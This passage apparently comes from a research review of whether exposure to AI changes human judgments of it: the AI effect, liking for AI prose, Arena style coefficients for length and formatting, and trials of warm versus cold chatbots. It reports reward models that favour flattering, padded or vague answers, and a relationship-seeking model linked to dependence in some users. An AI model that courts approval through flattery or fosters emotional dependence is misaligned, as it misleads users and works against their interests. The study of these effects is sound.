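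Written rules still leave gaps. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving the Riemann hypothesis, but it has not decided whether to pay for a proof found with AI. Its president says the rules come from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

Clear rules also do not settle how impressed people should be. For a test called First Proof, mathematicians chose ten unpublished results from their own research and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model seemed to get five right and Google DeepMind's six. Litt said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models did better than he had expected. In a second round, the best model again scored six out of ten, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*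 (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI fell short of top mathematicians. The two rounds used different problems, so the matching scores do not show that anyone's standards rose in between.

People can also dismiss AI results for opposite reasons. Critics dismissed Deep Blue because they understood its method, while critics of the Riemann proof dismiss it because they do not understand the argument. If the same person made both complaints, it would be fair to ask what machine success they would accept.

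Researchers could test this more directly by describing a task, saying that a machine has done it, and asking people how much intelligence the task takes. They would tell some people that the machine can do nothing else, and others that it is also good at many unrelated tasks. The versatile machine should impress people more if they are judging the quality of the test, but if they are protecting human status, they should play down both machines.

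People may also be less impressed because they are less surprised. After the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market implied a better than 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. One standard measure of surprise is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by an event's probability. By that measure, a solution would have brought 4.3 bits of surprise at the old price and would bring less than 1 bit at the new one. Mowshowitz thinks the market overreacted, but also that 5% had been too low. People who react mildly to a solution may still consider it as great an achievement as they would have before.

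### Impressive is not the same as good enough

Users decide whether to accept an answer separately from whether it impresses them. Few people still marvel at calculators, but they accept a calculator's answers because those answers are correct. The Riemann proof astonished mathematicians, but someone who wanted to know why the hypothesis is true would reject its 17 million lines of code as an explanation.

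The AI effect therefore does not imply that people set a higher bar for acceptable answers. A person could decide that writing a good summary takes no intelligence and still be satisfied with every summary a chatbot writes. Arena voters increasingly rejected models that had not changed, which is evidence about whether they found the answers good enough, not whether they thought the models were intelligent.

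The two judgments could still share a cause. Better AI may raise people's adaptation level, so that an old result seems both less remarkable and less acceptable. Researchers could test this by asking the same people, over several months, how impressive they find a saved answer and whether they would use it. If people found the answer less impressive but remained just as willing to use it, their standard for an acceptable answer would not have risen.

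## Does familiarity make people like machine-written text more?

People often like a thing a little more after seeing it several times. If this holds for writing, people who read a lot of AI text should come to like its style more. The evidence so far is indirect. In blind comparisons, general readers often like AI prose and trained writers often dislike it, but those comparisons don't measure whether readers' preferences change as they read more of it.

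### From nonsense words to a style

The mere exposure effect is an increase in liking that comes only from having encountered something before. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested it on 72 people who thought they were learning to pronounce foreign words. There were twelve nonsense words, and each person saw ten of them between 1 and 25 times and never saw the other two. Zajonc then told people the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess whether each meant something good or bad. People guessed better meanings for words they had seen more often, and this held for all twelve words. Easier pronunciation can't fully explain this, because the effect also appeared with made-up Chinese-like characters that people only looked at, for about two seconds at a time.

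A model's style runs through thousands of different texts, so familiarity would have to make readers like the style itself, not just a text they have already seen. Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, found that this can happen with strings of letters. They showed 36 people sixteen strings, five times each, that all obeyed a set of rules about which letters could follow which. Without being told about the rules, these people then rated how much they liked 24 new strings on a seven-point scale. New strings that obeyed the rules scored 4.29, and strings that broke them scored 3.89. Another 22 people who had seen no strings beforehand rated the same two groups 3.54 and 3.67 respectively, so the rule-following strings were not more likeable to begin with.

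Letter strings are very different from prose, and Zajonc mentions an earlier experiment that found no effect of repetition with ordinary English words. This may be because people have already seen such words thousands of times, so a few more exposures add little. AI models also use ordinary words, so any effect would have to come from the less familiar ways in which they combine those words. The Psychologist also describes researchers who did not find the effect with faces.

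### Ease, and what happens when people notice it

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) explain the effect of familiarity on liking by fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. Familiar things are easier to process, which feels pleasant, and people attribute that feeling to the thing itself. In one of their experiments, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline shown too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and liked the picture more.

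In another experiment, people liked a picture more when a related word came before it. This effect disappeared when the researchers told them that background music might be affecting their feelings about the pictures. Once people could attribute the pleasant feeling to the music, they stopped treating it as a reason to like the picture.

This account makes two predictions about AI prose. First, conventional phrasing and tidy structure should appeal to people from the start, because they have met both in human writing all their lives, and a model's text should become even easier to read as they read more of it. Second, readers who suspect that an answer seems good only because it sounds like every other ChatGPT answer should discount that feeling. They would lose the extra liking that came from familiarity, but the theory doesn't predict that they would like the text less than a newcomer does.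 They might not discount the feeling entirely, since Reber and colleagues suspect that people still enjoy ease that comes from a real quality of an object, such as clarity.

Repetition can also make people like something less. In 1989 Robert Bornstein combined two decades of experiments and found a moderate average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (2017), Montoya, Horton and colleagues estimated 268 curves of liking against exposure from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise and then fall. The fall appeared with things people saw but not with things they heard. It may also depend on whether people notice the repetition. Reber and colleagues describe a study in which liking rose over the first nine exposures. By the 27th, it had gone up if the repetition was hard to notice and down if it was obvious.

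As a made-up example of this curve, suppose a reader's liking for a model's style changes by 0.2n − 0.01n² points after n weeks of regular use. The change peaks at 1 point in week 10 and returns to zero in week 20. In week 15 the reader is tiring of the style but still likes it 0.75 points more than a newcomer does. A reader in week 5 is also at 0.75, so a survey comparing the two would find no effect of familiarity. Zajonc's experiments stopped at 25 exposures, so they don't show where the peak would be for someone who has read thousands of chatbot answers.

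Any of these changes would alter the taste weight w that a reader gives to the style, and so could change which of two answers the reader prefers.

### Blind tests of AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. The graduates and the models wrote passages of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. Then 28 of the graduates and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The researchers repeated the test with versions of ChatGPT that they had each trained further on one author's complete works.

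The paper reports odds ratios, which are the odds that the AI passage wins divided by the odds that the human passage wins. The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for quality means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The table converts all the results to percentages this way.

| Readers and question | Chose AI with instructions only | Chose AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
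| Trained writers, better writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, better writing | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The general readers agreed with one another about quality only slightly more than they would by chance (0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. The general readers' 57% therefore does not reflect a shared taste for AI prose.

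The trained writers' dislike was tied to recognisable AI habits. The more confidently a software detector flagged a first-round passage as AI, the less likely they were to choose it, a pattern that was much weaker among general readers. The detector caught 97% of the AI passages in the first round but only 3% after the extra training, when the trained writers' preference also reversed. Measurable style features, especially the number of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection and dislike in the first round, so most of that link remains unexplained.

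The comparison does not show which group had read more AI text, so it cannot establish that the trained writers had passed the peak of the curve and the general readers had not. The two groups also differed in how well they knew fiction, and people who know a form well may find the conventional version dull whoever made it. Reber and colleagues mention a similar split in music, where novices preferred typical chord progressions and experts did not. The trained writers were also judging work by people with much the same training, though never their own work.

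General readers more clearly prefer AI writing when they are rating poems. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who had written them. Five were by poets including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five were by ChatGPT 3.5. On a seven-point quality scale, the AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human ones 4.18. A plausible reason is that the AI poems were easier to read, since few modern readers find Chaucer easy. But the ratings come from one sitting, so they cannot show whether reading ChatGPT's writing had led people to like it more.

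### Crediting the good ones to humans

After rating each poem, people in the same experiment guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. They were right 47.3% of the time, slightly below chance. For each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess "human". This link was about as strong for AI poems as for human ones.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found the same tendency in an online test with 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. The 9,152 people in the analysis were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% had an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed a human had made it.

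These correlations could arise because people take their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author, or because they enjoy a work more when they already suspect that a human made it. Other participants in the poetry experiment were told who had supposedly written the poems. Those who saw a famous poet's name gave ratings 0.81 points higher than those who read that an AI program had written them, so a fair test of style has to hide the source.

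If readers of everyday text behave the same way, they could come to like a model's writing without believing that they like AI writing. They would assume that people wrote the AI texts they enjoyed, and most of the texts they remembered as AI would be ones they disliked. Surveys asking people whether they like AI prose would then give less favorable results than blind tests.

### Learning to spot the style

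Hiding the source works only if readers can't recognise it. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language-technology researchers and students who knew AI text well. They told human from AI text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages, scoring 100% on Russian news but only about 50% on tweets in Arabic dialects. Human texts had more exact names, numbers and places, and varied more in length and structure. Wang and colleagues note that people in earlier studies often did little better than chance, particularly if they seldom used AI models. Those studies used different texts, so the gap could have several causes.

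These experienced readers preferred human and AI writing about equally often, but strongly favoured AI when they could not tell which was which. Recognising a text as AI may have lowered their opinion of it, as the AI label did with the poems, or the AI texts they failed to recognise may have been the best ones. Long experience of AI writing had not turned these readers against it, though nobody knows what they would have preferred beforehand.

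Practice can improve recognition quickly if people find out whether they were right. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short passages, one by a human and one by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had picked out the human text, and the others learned their score only at the end. People who got immediate feedback became more accurate and better at recognizing when they might be wrong, although each person saw only 17 pairs apart from attention checks. Those who had to wait for their score made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

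Everyday reading mostly resembles the condition without feedback. Someone who scrolls past hundreds of posts a day may grow more confident that they can spot AI text without getting better at it. Participants in the experiment said which passage was easier to read but not which one they preferred, so the results don't show whether learning to recognise AI text makes it less appealing.

### Borrowing a model's words

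After ChatGPT's release, words it often used, such as "delve", became more common in scientific abstracts and in recorded academic talks. People may have come to like the style, but the increase could also have other causes. A speaker may be reading from notes that ChatGPT helped to write. Someone who says "delve" unprompted may have picked it up from colleagues, or may use it because it comes to mind easily, even if they dislike hearing it from others.

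People can also like a style without copying it. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people had eight minutes to find an embassy on a map, using directions from a chatbot. Half got a friendly version and half a terse one. People were about 6 points more satisfied with the friendly version, on a scale from 19 to 133. But their messages did not get longer, and their overall style did not move closer to that of the version they used.

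Some narrower features did match. People's word use correlated with NAVI's in 15 of 37 categories, such as numbers and personal pronouns, though for conjunctions the correlation was negative. But NAVI was replying to what people wrote, so it may have been following their wording, and discussing the same streets could also have led both to use similar words. A few minutes of asking for directions is also a weak test of how months of daily use might change someone's vocabulary.

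In the same experiment, familiarity seemed to go with liking. For each step up a seven-point scale of how often people used chatbots, their satisfaction with NAVI was about 2.6 points higher, even though frequent users were less likely to find the embassy. However, the liking may have come first, since people who enjoy chatbots will naturally use them more. Zajonc saw the same problem in people's preference for common flowers over rare ones. Seeing so many roses might make people like them, but roses might also be common because people already liked them.

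### Tired of the em dash

Many readers now treat certain habits, such as em dashes, "delve" and "it's not just this, it's that", as signs of AI writing, and they often say they are sick of them. This fits the falling side of the upside-down U, since the repetition is obvious and people have seen a lot of it. But people can also come to dislike a habit because of what they think it reveals about the writer. Someone who takes an em dash as proof that the writer couldn't be bothered to write may dislike it as soon as they hear that it is linked to AI.

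These explanations lead to different predictions. If repetition wears people out, they should also tire of a phrase that a human columnist overuses, and they should tire of an AI phrase even if they have never heard that it is an AI habit. If people dislike the phrase because it suggests that AI wrote the text, their opinion should drop when they learn of the link, even if they don't see the phrase again. Online complaints can't show which explanation is right, because the people who complain have usually both seen the phrase many times and heard that it is supposed to be a sign of AI.

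Developers have responded to such complaints. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes when users told it to. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest that removing a model's habits can make even demanding readers like its writing, though their extra training changed far more than punctuation. Such changes also make it harder to track people's tastes over time.

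### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read different amounts of one prose style and then tested their preferences blind. Gordon and Holyoak did nearly that with letter strings, and their design would also work with prose.

To test the effect of familiarity, researchers would need two unfamiliar writing styles, because almost everyone has already read some text by ChatGPT. They could train two models to write equally clear prose with different rhythm, phrasing and sentence structure, then keep the models unchanged during the study. They would randomly assign each volunteer to one model and to 10, 50 or 250 texts, such as news summaries or recipes, to read over several weeks. The study would need at least three amounts of reading because liking might rise and then fall with exposure, and two amounts on either side of the peak could produce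 the same ratings.

Everyone would then choose between new pairs of texts, one in each style, with the same facts and no mention of AI. Suppose people who had read style A chose it 56% of the time, and people who had read style B chose A 50% of the time. The 6-point difference would be the effect of familiarity, even if A was the better style. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent choices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and more if each person made several choices.

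Two additions would help explain the result. Just before the volunteers choose, the researchers could tell half of them that familiar prose can seem better than it is. If fluency causes the preference, the familiar style's advantage should shrink in that half. After choosing, all the volunteers could try to identify texts by the model they had been reading, which would show whether those who had turned against the style were mainly those who could recognise it.

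## Do users acquire a taste for long, heavily formatted answers?

People tend to choose longer answers, and often ones with bold text, headings and lists. Training on those choices makes models write longer answers. Neither fact shows that using AI changes people's taste. The published figures show no clear rise in the weight people give to length or formatting, but they are weak evidence because they don't track the same people's choices over time.

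An acquired taste would mean that the taste weight w rises with exposure. If someone's w for formatting is 0.2 before they use a chatbot and still 0.2 after two years of daily use, they like formatting but did not learn to like it from AI. Answers can also grow longer while everyone's w stays the same, because developers keep training models to win votes.

### How style control works

In August 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* traced part of this to the length and formatting of answers. It introduced style control, a statistical adjustment that separates the effect of length and formatting on votes from the effect of an answer's other qualities.

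The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for how the two answers differ in some feature, such as length:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β(A) − β(B) + γ × z]))

Here β is a model's strength, z is how much more of the feature answer A has than the other answer, and γ is the feature's coefficient. The regression estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. If γ is zero, the feature makes no difference. With several features, each has its own γ and z. The coefficient is roughly the voters' average taste weight w.

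LMSYS calculates z for length by first dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales these values so that a z of 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. It treats the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items the same way.

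In August 2024 the coefficient for length was 0.249. If two models are equally strong and A's answer is one standard deviation longer than B's by this measure, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56.2%. A 43-point lead on Arena's rating scale would have the same effect. The coefficient for bold text was only 0.019, so a difference of one standard deviation in bold text would raise A's chance from 50% to 50.5%.

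Small advantages like these add up when a model writes long answers in every contest. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The formatting coefficients are small partly because the regression also controls for length and attributes most of the style effect to it. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone, but fell to 0.031 when it also controlled for length, because long answers usually contain more lists. LMSYS also warned that length can correlate with substance. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more likely to be right, so γ partly measures a preference for good answers.

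### How much people reward length and formatting

The preference for length also appears outside Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Each person wrote a prompt, saw up to four answers and scored each from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and for other features of the text. Lists and headings were associated with an increase of 1.93 points, and relevance to the prompt with an increase of 3.69.

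People also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, so some may have used length as a sign of information rather than liking it for its own sake. The models were instructed to stay under 50 words, and the median answer was 57 words long, so the results don't show whether people prefer longer answers when the answers run to hundreds of words.

A survey before the conversations asked people how much they cared about seven qualities, including factuality, creativity and helpfulness. Their rankings of these qualities were a poor guide to how much they rewarded length. Their written comments were a better guide, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The researchers searched for requests about length with text-matching rules and found that 24% of people had asked at least once for longer or more detailed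 answers, and 7% for shorter ones. The rules missed most requests, so both figures are probably too low.

People differed a great deal in how much they rewarded length. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spread their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter answer, other things being equal. The average could therefore change simply because different people are rating.

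*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes in French from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Answers there were much longer, with a median of 691 tokens. Length mattered less once answers were long. In contests between shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% in contests between longer ones.

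Bold text was the formatting feature most strongly tied to winning. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning after adjusting for other formatting, and 11.0% higher odds after also adjusting for length and language. For two equally strong models, 11.0% higher odds means winning 52.6% of the time. Lists had no clear effect of their own. These figures are not comparable with Arena's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference between the two answers' values, while LMSYS divided that difference by the sum of the values.

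Users may have good reasons to like formatting. Headings can help them find the relevant part of a long answer, and better models may organise their answers better. If formatting only misled voters, adjusting for it should make a ranking agree more closely with tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. Across 38 models, the correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, was 0.717 for the raw Compar:IA ranking and 0.703 for the ranking adjusted for formatting. The difference could easily be due to chance.

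### What training adds

Preference models, which include reward models and AI systems that act as judges, can exaggerate the tastes in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, for example by padding it with redundant phrases, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Both versions in the final pair were therefore rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would cancel out.

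For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with the preference models' choices. Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice but at −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models therefore tended to favour answers with more of these features, which people slightly disliked.

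The results varied widely by feature. People and reward models disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs for lists, where both usually chose the list, but on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models chose padded answers about 60% of the time. People's dislike of padding doesn't contradict the Arena results, because longer answers on Arena often contain more information.

A slight preference in the training data may be enough to cause a strong one in the reward model. In a sample of the data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference will always score the answer with jargon higher when it would otherwise score the two equally.

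Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on examples that marked the exaggerated answer as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement about lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retraining had partly removed a preference that people shared.

Training on human ratings can make a chatbot's answers longer too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also adapted to each person. Their opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, although most answers in the training data were short.

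In a blind comparison of four models, each extra 100 characters in an opening answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The trained models did better than the original, but much of their lead disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. So answers can grow longer without any change in users' tastes, because people already slightly prefer longer answers and training turns that preference into longer answers. The length of today's chatbot answers is therefore poor evidence of what users have come to like.

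### Has the preference grown?

If exposure strengthened the taste for length and formatting, Arena's style coefficients should have risen as its visitors read more AI answers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, gives a new set of coefficients. The table compares them with those from August 2024.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
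| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

Three of the four coefficients fell slightly. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win 55.9% of the time by the 2025 figure, down from 56.2% by the earlier one.

Even this small change may not reflect a change in people's taste. The 2025 analysis also adjusted for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer's tone was, and adding features can lower the coefficient for length even if nobody votes differently. In the 2024 analysis, adding formatting lowered it from 0.267 to 0.249, a larger drop than the one between the two analyses. The two analyses may also share some votes, which would make their results more alike.

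In July 2025 LMArena reported that its style coefficients had been "fairly stable" over time. It analysed votes only from 17 April to 25 July, so a slow change would have been hard to see. It also replaced its website during that time.

The Compar:IA votes, released in July 2026, are more recent, but Zilinskas and colleagues did not estimate separate coefficients for different dates. They resampled the votes by week only to check how uncertain their overall results were. The data also have no user codes, so they cannot show whether people who vote often favour formatting more than newcomers do.

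One result from Compar:IA is only weak evidence against an acquired taste. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. People chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations differed in other ways. Those who continued also had more to judge the models by, such as the models' responses to corrections. The additional exposure was only a few replies, which is very different from months of use.

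*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared experienced and inexperienced users mainly on how well their stated priorities matched their ratings, and found no detectable difference. This does not show whether experienced users gave length more weight. In another test, the researchers let the weights on length and other features vary with people's demographics and AI experience, and predictions of which answers people would prefer became 0.55 percentage points less accurate. If experience had a large effect on these weights, accuracy should have improved, but a small effect could easily have been lost among the many other things the model had to estimate.

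Kirk and colleagues have the best data on how the same people changed over time. In September 2025, they brought back 530 PRISM participants, almost two years after the original study. The share who used AI language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. The researchers showed participants their 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. About 47% edited the text, mostly in small ways. When the researchers grouped the preferences by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

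This is some evidence against a large change in what people want, but it is based on what they say they want. In the 2023 data, people's broad priorities were a poor predictor of how much they rewarded length. People may also find it easier to approve an old statement than to write a new one.

Comparing how these 530 people rated short and long answers in each of the two years would be a more direct test. The answers were of similar length in both years, which would make the comparison easier. But in 2025 the longer answers came mostly from the models trained on PRISM ratings, so it would be hard to tell whether people had come to like length more or liked other qualities of those models.

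### Why a stable coefficient could hide a change

The average can stay the same even as individual voters change. Suppose all of Arena's voters start with a weight of 0.24 for length. A year later, half of them remain, and their weight has risen to 0.30. The other half have been replaced by newcomers with a weight of 0.18. The average is still 0.24, although everyone who stayed has acquired a stronger taste for long answers. For this to happen, newcomers must care less about length than the people they replace, which is less plausible if the newcomers have been using chatbots elsewhere.

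The coefficient also depends on how much the models' answers differ in length. Because style control measures differences in standard deviations, the coefficient equals the weight per unit of relative length difference, multiplied by the standard deviation of that difference. If the standard deviation was 0.30 in 2024, a coefficient of 0.249 would mean a weight of 0.83 per unit. If answers then became more similar in length and the standard deviation fell to 0.24, the same coefficient would mean a weight of 1.04, so the taste for length would have grown by a quarter with no change in the published figure.

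On Compar:IA, extra length had much less effect on which answer users preferred when both answers were already long. If typical answers grow from 200 to 700 tokens, the length coefficient could therefore fall just because most people already have enough detail. A growing taste for length could cancel out that fall.

In the PRISM data, people gave more weight to an answer's length when they had written a longer prompt or were discussing a controversial topic. If a site's visitors start asking longer questions, the coefficient on length could therefore rise without anyone's taste changing.

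The stable coefficients are therefore mild evidence against a large acquired taste shared by most voters, because other changes would have had to offset it almost exactly. The coefficients are much weaker evidence against a small effect, or one that appears only in heavy users. Some people might also come to like formatting more while others tire of it, since familiarity can have either effect.

### How to test for an acquired taste

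Researchers could start with the log of Arena votes that Chen and colleagues used to study rejections. With its answer lengths and voter codes, they could let the weight on length change with time:

weight on length = γ + δ × months since the voter's first vote

If the analysis compared each voter only with themselves, a positive δ would mean that the same people had come to favour longer answers. It should use the actual difference in length, without rescaling it each month, so that a change in the models is not mistaken for a change in taste. It should also adjust for prompt and answer length.

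The preference for stronger models held steady in 2024, but users' taste for length could still have grown. That would help the stronger model in pairs where it writes more and hurt it in pairs where it writes less, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their overall figure could hide such opposite changes. Comparing the two kinds of pairs would test only for a taste for length, because the log has no counts of headings or bold text.

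An experiment could show whether exposure to long, heavily formatted answers causes users to prefer them. Researchers would randomly assign people to use one of four versions of the same assistant for two months, with answers that are either short or long and either plain or heavily formatted. Length and heavy formatting usually occur together, and using all four combinations would separate their effects.

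Before and after the two months, everyone would choose between the same kinds of saved answers, without knowing which model wrote them. The two answers in each pair would have the same words, but only one would have headings, bold text and bullet points, so that the choices measure the taste for formatting. The weight w is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the formatted answer. If people who used the formatted assistant chose formatted answers 60% of the time at first and 66% at the end, their weight would have risen from 0.405 to 0.663. If the weight stayed at 0.405 for people who used the plain assistant, exposure would have raised w by about 0.26. Repeating the choices some months later would show whether the change lasted.

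Length is harder to test, because adding words usually adds content. Researchers would need some pairs in which the longer answer adds useful detail and others in which it adds only padding. If people who had used the long-answer assistant became more likely to choose the longer answer in both kinds of pair, they would have acquired a taste for length itself. An increase only in the pairs with useful detail would mean they had learned to expect more thorough answers.

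## Do users acquire a taste for flattery and warmth?

People like a warm chatbot better than a cold one at first, but the difference shrinks over weeks of daily use. Over the same weeks, they can become sadder about giving it up and more interested in AI companionship. Many people also prefer a flattering AI as soon as they try one. Large randomised trials support these findings, but give much less support to the idea that exposure raises the taste weight w, so that the same person comes to value warmth or flattery more. None of the trials had people compare warm and cold answers before and after weeks of use.

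### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler, for example, may still feel a strong pull towards a slot machine that is no longer much fun.

In developers' data, a thumbs-up mostly records liking, while a user's return the next day may record wanting. The formula u = quality + w × style describes how good an answer seems, so it covers liking but not wanting.

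### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested both over a month. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, that made it seek a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express emotion, claim experiences of its own and show interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Unlike the effect of a written instruction, the change persisted when users asked the model to behave differently.

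The researchers made five versions of the model, from coldest (−1) to warmest (+1), and randomly assigned one to each of 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters, and half debated government policy. After each conversation, they rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

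In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people liking the cold models more. Warm and cold models scored about the same for helpfulness throughout.

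Kirk and colleagues call the fall in the warm models' ratings habituation, a weakening response to something people meet repeatedly. Both the fall and the rise could occur because people judge a model's warmth against the level they are used to, called their adaptation level. Suppose Ana and Ben both start with an adaptation level of 5 out of 10. Ana gets a model with a warmth of 8 and Ben gets one with a warmth of 2, so the gaps are +3 and −3. After a month, Ana's level has risen to 7 and Ben's has fallen to 3. The gaps are now +1 and −1, so the warm model's lead has shrunk from 6 points to 2.

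In this example, neither person's taste for warmth has changed. If either of them tried both models, the warm one would still score 6 points higher. But Ana's standard has risen, which her falling ratings would hide. She would find the cold model worse than she would have at the start, with a gap of −5 instead of −3.

Alternatively, users may come to enjoy warmth less, so that w itself falls. The warm model's lead would then shrink even for someone who tried both. The trial can't separate these explanations because each person used only one version. Researchers could separate them by having everyone rate the same saved conversations, some warm and some cold, in the first and last weeks.

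Moderately warm models (+0.5) were the most engaging, and people liked the warmest version less. A single taste weight can't describe this, because extra warmth makes a cold model more appealing but a very warm one less so. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of 0.28, fairly close to the most engaging level.

### Sadder to stop

To measure wanting, the researchers asked participants every Friday how much they agreed that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale, and faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when the daily conversations were about to end. Some of it may have been sadness about the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they enjoyed. But everyone received the same pay, so pay can't explain why the sadness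 grew faster among people with warmer models.

At the end of the study, people who had used warm models rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used cold ones, after adjusting for their answers at the start. Among 1,506 other people who had only one session, the difference was 1.29 points, which could easily be due to chance.

This suggests that repetition matters, but the timing of the questions also differed. The researchers asked the first group straight after their last conversation and the second group a month after their only one, so any effect of a single session had time to fade. The 5.83-point difference is between warm and cold models, so some of it may come from cold models putting people off AI companionship.

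Participants could also stay on at the end, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. About 44% did, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. On average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to cold models as to warm ones, so this behaviour supports an effect of warmth less strongly than the questionnaires do.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual trends and found that liking and sadness at parting both rose for 45.2% of people. For 23.0%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. This estimate partly reflects the earlier result that liking fell on average for warm models and rose for cold ones. More people in the warm group would therefore show falling liking even if warmth had no effect on sadness.

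A month with a warm model had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with a month with a cold one.

### Three weeks of agreement

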